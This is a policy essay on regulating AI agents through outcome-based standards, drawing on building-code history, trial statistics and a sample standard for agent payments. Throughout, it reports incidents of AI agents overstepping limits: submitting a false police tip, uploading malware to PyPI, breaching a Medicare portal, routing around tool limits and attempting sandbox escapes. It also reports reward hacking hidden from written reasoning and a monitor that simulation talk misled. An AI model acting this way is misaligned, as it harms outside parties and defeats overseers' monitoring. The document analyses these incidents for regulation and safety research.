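| Guidance on permissions, logs and identity | The American insurers' model code of 1905 | Software can enforce many of the limits automatically |
| Duty to disclose that a system is AI | London's wall thicknesses, which anyone could check | Disclosure doesn't prevent damage |

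Management-based regulation is the best single description of the new laws, but the rules for agents do several different jobs. Courts compensate some victims, safety plans deal with dangers nobody fully understands yet, and the voluntary guidance covers mistakes people already know how to prevent. Agents are therefore not at a management-based "stage", and building regulation didn't pass through separate stages either.

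The compulsory rules are thinnest for the agent as a whole, including whatever it can access. A small company can build an agent on someone else's model and connect it to customers' bank accounts. None of the main AI laws in force in Europe or California generally requires the company to cap the agent's payments or log them.

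## When an outcome-based standard for AI agents would be feasible

A legislature could require companies to cap their agents' payments. Or it could limit how many payments may go wrong and let each company decide how to stay within the limit. Judging by the building record, a limit of this kind works only under six conditions:

1. People can define the harm and count it, as Nordic regulators did when they turned annoying footsteps into a limit of 58 decibels.
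2. A test predicts how often the harm will occur in use, which the small-scale tests behind Class 0 did not do for cladding.
3. The checkers are competent and independent, unlike some of the bodies that Grenfell's manufacturers paid.
4. Reports of failures reach the rule-maker quickly, whereas New Zealand's walls rotted for years before anyone saw the pattern.
5. Somebody can pay when the check was wrong, as French insurers can after a builder goes bankrupt.
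6. A firm that can't afford to prove its own design can follow a safe recipe, as most builders still do under performance codes.

Agents already meet the first condition for some harms. They do worse on the other five, but most of those problems look fixable for frequent, visible harms such as wrong payments.

### Harms that people can count

Counting wrong payments means comparing what the customer approved with what left the account. Hadfield and Clark give a similar example of a measurable outcome, how often a system approves fraudulent transactions. They would also let governments set vaguer outcomes, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Somebody would then have to decide what "reasonably" means, as English builders had to decide what "adequately" meant.

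Much of what agents do wrong is harder to define. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model used the form to submit a false tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or use accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but it had not forbidden filling in forms. If the standard prohibited "unauthorised actions", the company could argue that the model had broken no instruction, but a limit on false statements to public bodies would clearly cover the tip.

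The failures also need to be comparable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and using link-shortening services to get around a limit in the model's browsing tool. A regulator that counted each as one failure would get a fairly meaningless total. Case studies can help distinguish between kinds of failure. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog describe agents that altered records or hid code changes, and argue that evaluators can measure similar failures once they have a concrete example.

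### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose an agent makes one unauthorised payment in every 100,000. The chance that it gets through 300,000 payments without a single failure is 0.99999 to the power of 300,000, or about 5%. So if 300,000 independent, representative trials produce no failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. More generally:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean trials

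Showing that a model's failure rate is below 1 in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure. Anthropic used 150 runs when it tried to reproduce one of the incidents in which Claude attacked outside organisations. Even if all 150 had been clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 2%.

To show that it fails no more than once in 100,000 payments, an agent needs 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 with one. Even a good agent that fails once in a million payments, a tenth of the limit, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. A regulator could instead run about 1.05 million trials and allow up to five failures, which would give the public the same protection and pass the good agent more than 99% of the time.

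This many test runs is manageable for payments, because a computer can simulate many thousands of them overnight. Longer tasks take much longer to test. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. At 10 hours each, 300,000 runs would take 3 million hours, or about 12 days with 10,000 copies of the agent working at once. A large developer could perhaps afford that for an important release, but a start-up couldn't.

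The formula also assumes that the agent stays the same, that the trials are independent, and that they resemble real use. The table starts with 300,000 clean trials and breaks one assumption at a time:

| What changes | Trials that still count | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The developer updates the model and runs 10,000 new trials | 10,000 | About 1 in 3,300 |
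| The trials were 300 tasks repeated 1,000 times each, and any flaw appears in every repeat of a task or in none | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| The trials left out a kind of task that makes up 1% of real use | 300,000, but only for the other 99% | About 1 in 100 |

All the old trials should be discarded after an update, even though most updates probably change little, because developers can't yet reliably tell which updates matter. For example, Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, but it later behaved worse than the company's other recent models, and Anthropic now thinks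 that removing the exercises was a mistake.

The third row is about shared flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs of one evaluation because the company shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. The four attacks are evidence of one mistake rather than four, and a thousand clean repeats of an exercise with a different name would not have exposed it. Testers learn more from 300,000 varied tasks than from many repeats of a few tasks, but varied tasks take more work to write.

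An unrepresentative test is the worst of these problems, because more trials don't fix it. Suppose 1% of real requests are impossible to fulfil as stated, the test contains none of them, and the agent does something harmful in 1% of such cases. The true failure rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit, and testing millions more ordinary requests would not reveal these failures.

### Do tests predict what agents do in use?

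Something like this happened at Anthropic, where a model must break into a practice computer and find hidden text in standard cybersecurity evaluations. In the four incidents that Anthropic has now disclosed, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

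Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal that the model might behave this badly. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against reading these as rates for everyday use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such situations occur outside testing.

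The choice of test can greatly change the result. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, that model behaved destructively in 18–25% of coding tests in which the testers had written the start of its response. Monitoring of its work found that it got around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses. The two figures measure different behaviours, so they don't contradict each other, but a regulator would reach very different conclusions depending on which one it treated as "the failure rate".

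A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in use. The usual worry is that it will behave better, and Anthropic expects this problem to grow as models improve. In Anthropic's reconstruction, however, the models took severely harmful actions only in runs where their written reasoning treated the systems or the people as fake. A test that looks artificial may therefore exaggerate the danger, and a model that mistakes a real situation for a test may behave in ways the developer saw only in simulations. Because the test result could be wrong in either direction, a regulator can't simply add a safety margin to it.

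The regulator also cannot fully trust what a model writes about its reasons. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers later restarted it from points midway through the incident and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. A small training run that wasn't part of any product penalised shortcuts that showed up in the model's reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share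 of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If that 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, then there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. An inspector who relied on the written reasoning would have found about 89 of the original 100 and 80 of the later 126, and so would have reported a decrease when shortcuts had increased.

Automated inspectors have a similar weakness. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems over the record of the PyPI incident, and the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because talk of a simulation in the model's reasoning made them look permissible. When the reasoning was removed, the same system flagged about half. It therefore seems best for an outcome-based standard to count what the agent did, such as which payment it sent, and to use its explanation only as a clue to the cause.

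Developers can release an agent to a few customers with a low spending limit and count its failures in real use, which engineers cannot do for rare fires or earthquakes. These trials are representative of normal work because customers give the agent real tasks. They are less informative about attacks, since criminals may not target an agent that can spend only $50.

### Who checks the agents?

Some developers now let outsiders see a great deal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents over eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. Preparing for the investigation has already proved useful, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering records for METR. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon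 also has sections on independent outside testing for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and for manipulation.

But METR has this access only because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas an official inspector wouldn't need the company's permission. A start-up that connects someone else's model to customers' bank accounts will probably have no assessor at all.

Independence doesn't guarantee competence. One outside partner built all four evaluations that went wrong at Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no products to sell, also had an incident while testing Mythos 5. So a standard would need to set requirements for the test laboratory, such as proof that its computers can't reach the internet.

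### Could governments license private regulators?

The licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose could ease the shortage of checkers. The government would set the outcome and audit each private regulator by whether its clients achieved it. A private regulator could inspect in any way that worked, for example by automatically sampling a bank's transactions. It could also operate in many countries at once, with a licence from each. The authors expect competition to attract investment in better methods of inspection, which they doubt the public sector would develop. (Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would supervise.)

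The proposal would improve on the current arrangement in one respect, because a private regulator that missed too many failures could lose its licence. But it depends heavily on measurement. Coglianese and colleagues caution that performance standards only work if government agencies can specify, measure and monitor performance, and that the necessary information may be difficult or impossible to get. A government that licensed private regulators would still need to know whether the outcome occurred to judge how well they were working.

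Each side is right about some failures, depending on how often they happen. Suppose one private regulator's clients make an unauthorised payment once in 100,000 payments, and another's do so twice in 100,000. If each group makes 2 million similar payments, the government should see about 20 failures in the first group and 40 in the second. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so the government could act on it within weeks or months. But suppose the failure is a disaster that happens once in 50 years under a careful regulator and once in 25 years under a careless one. Probably neither regulator will see a disaster in the next decade, and companies will prefer whichever is cheaper and less intrusive.

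New Zealand's private building certifiers were able to compete on leniency for years. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every situation, and their clearest examples involve frequent events. Their idea therefore seems promising for payments, fraud and perhaps minor accidents, but Coglianese's caution rules it out for catastrophes. We have little evidence about the cases in between. Several participants at the 2002 workshop thought performance standards were probably preferable in most situations, but acknowledged that hardly anyone had measured this.

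### How quickly failures come to light

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to the Australian parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
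| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after searching billions of old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The prime minister still said the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The company caused most of the delay, but the government also took nine days to pass on an email. A regulator with one well-known address for such reports could cheaply fix the government's part of the delay.

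The Medicare case wasn't unusual. Philadelphia police learned of the false murder tip 81 days after the model sent it, going by the dates in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the latest cases "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

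The companies mostly found these incidents by searching old records. They could do this because agents, unlike rotting walls, leave logs, but a search can miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents but missed the fourth. It then ran an initial scan of about 481 million records, picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and found no others as serious.

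Three months is much shorter than the years New Zealand took to recognise its leaking walls, but it is still slow for agents, because by then the developer may have replaced the model and other developers may have released agents with the same fault. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is of limited help because it starts when the developer discovers the incident. A better rule would also require developers to look for incidents, for example by reviewing a random sample of their agents' actions every day.

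Rule-makers also need reports they can compare. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out the company's voluntary policy, and the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents includes *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). These are useful for learning what can go wrong, but a regulator can't calculate a failure rate from them because they don't record how many tasks went well.

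### Who can pay, and what small firms can follow

Insurers are partly retreating from covering AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If an insurer adopts them, a business's general liability policy may not cover its agent's mistakes. AIUC-1, the private standard linked to insurance, is a move toward insuring AI.

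Unauthorised payments ought to be insurable. Suppose a company's agent makes 10 million payments a year with an average value of $200. At the limit of 1 in 100,000, about 100 payments a year would be unauthorised, costing $20,000 before any recovery. The insurer's main concern is a bad update that sends every payment to the wrong place. The agent makes about 27,400 payments a day, so one such day would cost $5.5 million on average. If the bank blocks any payment above $500, the loss can't exceed $13.7 million a day. This prescriptive cap makes the outcome-based standard easier to insure because the insurer knows the maximum daily loss.

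Small firms need the cap even more. A company with a few hundred customers can't run 300,000 trials, and Coglianese and colleagues note that some firms prefer to be told what to do. The usual answer is a code of practice, which brings back the prescriptive rules that the performance standard was supposed to replace. That is a problem if the aim is to get rid of prescription, but less of one if the aim is to let large firms innovate while small ones stay safe. The regulator should test agents that follow the code against the same limit, so that the code doesn't become another Class 0.

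### A sample standard for unauthorised payments

A standard for agents that spend customers' money might look like this. All the figures are illustrative:

1. These rules apply to any company whose agent can send money from a customer's account.
2. A payment is unauthorised if its recipient, amount or purpose falls outside what the customer had approved before the money left. It counts even if the customer gets the money back.
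3. At most 1 payment in 100,000, and at most $1 in every $100,000 paid, may be unauthorised.
4. Before release, an assessor appointed by the regulator tests the agent on payments that the developer has not seen. The test includes impossible requests, ambiguous invoices and web pages with hidden instructions.
5. A new version may make real payments of up to $50 each until its record shows, with 95% confidence, that it meets the limit on the number of payments. Any change to the model, its instructions or its tools creates a new version.
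6. The company logs every payment and lets the assessor check a random sample each day. It reports each unauthorised payment within three days of finding it, and publishes the number of failures and the total number of payments every month.
7. The company refunds the customer within ten days, and holds insurance or a deposit large enough to cover one day's payments.
8. A company may skip rules 3 to 5 if the customer's bank limits the agent to $200 a day, pays only recipients whom the customer has personally approved, and holds each payment for 24 hours so that the customer can cancel it.

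A company with a million payments a month would need about nine days to collect the 300,000 clean payments in rule 5. One with 20,000 a month would need 15 months and would probably want to change the model by then, so it would do better to follow rule 8.

The limit by value in rule 3 makes the standard harder to game. Without it, a company could split each $1,000 bill into a thousand payments of $1, and one stolen bill would hardly affect the failure rate. The company could still have its agent ask for approval so often that customers stop reading the requests, and every payment would then count as authorised. This is the aspirin bottle problem again, and the assessor would have to check for it by asking a few customers what they thought they had approved.

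The count's reliability also depends on how many unauthorised payments are noticed. If customers and assessors notice only half of them, 300,000 apparently clean payments show only that the rate is below 1 in 50,000, and the company needs 600,000 to show that it is below 1 in 100,000. The assessor can measure the share noticed by secretly adding some wrong payments to the log and counting how many the checks catch.

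The figure of 1 in 100,000 is the weakest part of the draft. A regulator should probably start by measuring how often human bookkeepers and existing payment software pay the wrong person, as American engineers started from the beams people already trusted. If people make this mistake once in 5,000 payments, a limit of 1 in 100,000 might keep an agent off the market even though it makes fewer of these mistakes than people do.

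### Why rare catastrophes need other rules

Suppose an agent could shut down a hospital network, and society would accept this at most once in a billion tasks. Showing that the agent meets this limit would take 3 billion trials without a shutdown. If each lasted 10 hours, 10,000 copies of the agent would need about 340 years. Even then, the trials would be weak evidence unless they included the unusual circumstances that lead to such a disaster, and testers who could list all of those could probably prevent them directly. Monitoring after release doesn't help as it does for payments, because the first recorded failure may be the catastrophe. The developer might also be unable to pay for the damage.

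For such harms, prescriptive rules are better where people already know a control that works. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues described made the same exception for high risks and existing technologies known to work well. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test computers had been cut off from the internet as intended. A rule that test computers must have no internet connection is as easy to check as a rule on the thickness of a London wall. An inspector tries to open a web page from the computer, and the test may begin only if the page fails to open.

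Some controls are less certain but still measurable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that looks for attempts to escape from a test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A regulator could set a performance standard for this component alone, much as a fire door has its own rating even though nobody can state the chance that the whole building will burn. The standard could require the system to catch 99.9% of the escape attempts that an assessor stages. About 3,000 staged attempts without a miss would support that figure, as long as real attempts resemble the staged ones.

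Neither rule covers dangers that nobody has thought of. For those, a regulator can at most require the developer to keep looking and explain its reasoning, which is management-based regulation. Anthropic (2025) published an early example, a written argument that its models did not pose a significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's staff, or a public examiner with similar access, could check such an argument for flaws, but they would be judging its quality rather than measuring an outcome.

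Developers could still count near misses. In Anthropic's simulated coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. A rise in that figure after an update would be a good reason to delay a release. A fall would be weaker evidence of safety, because nobody has shown that models with fewer small escapes are less likely to cause a disaster.
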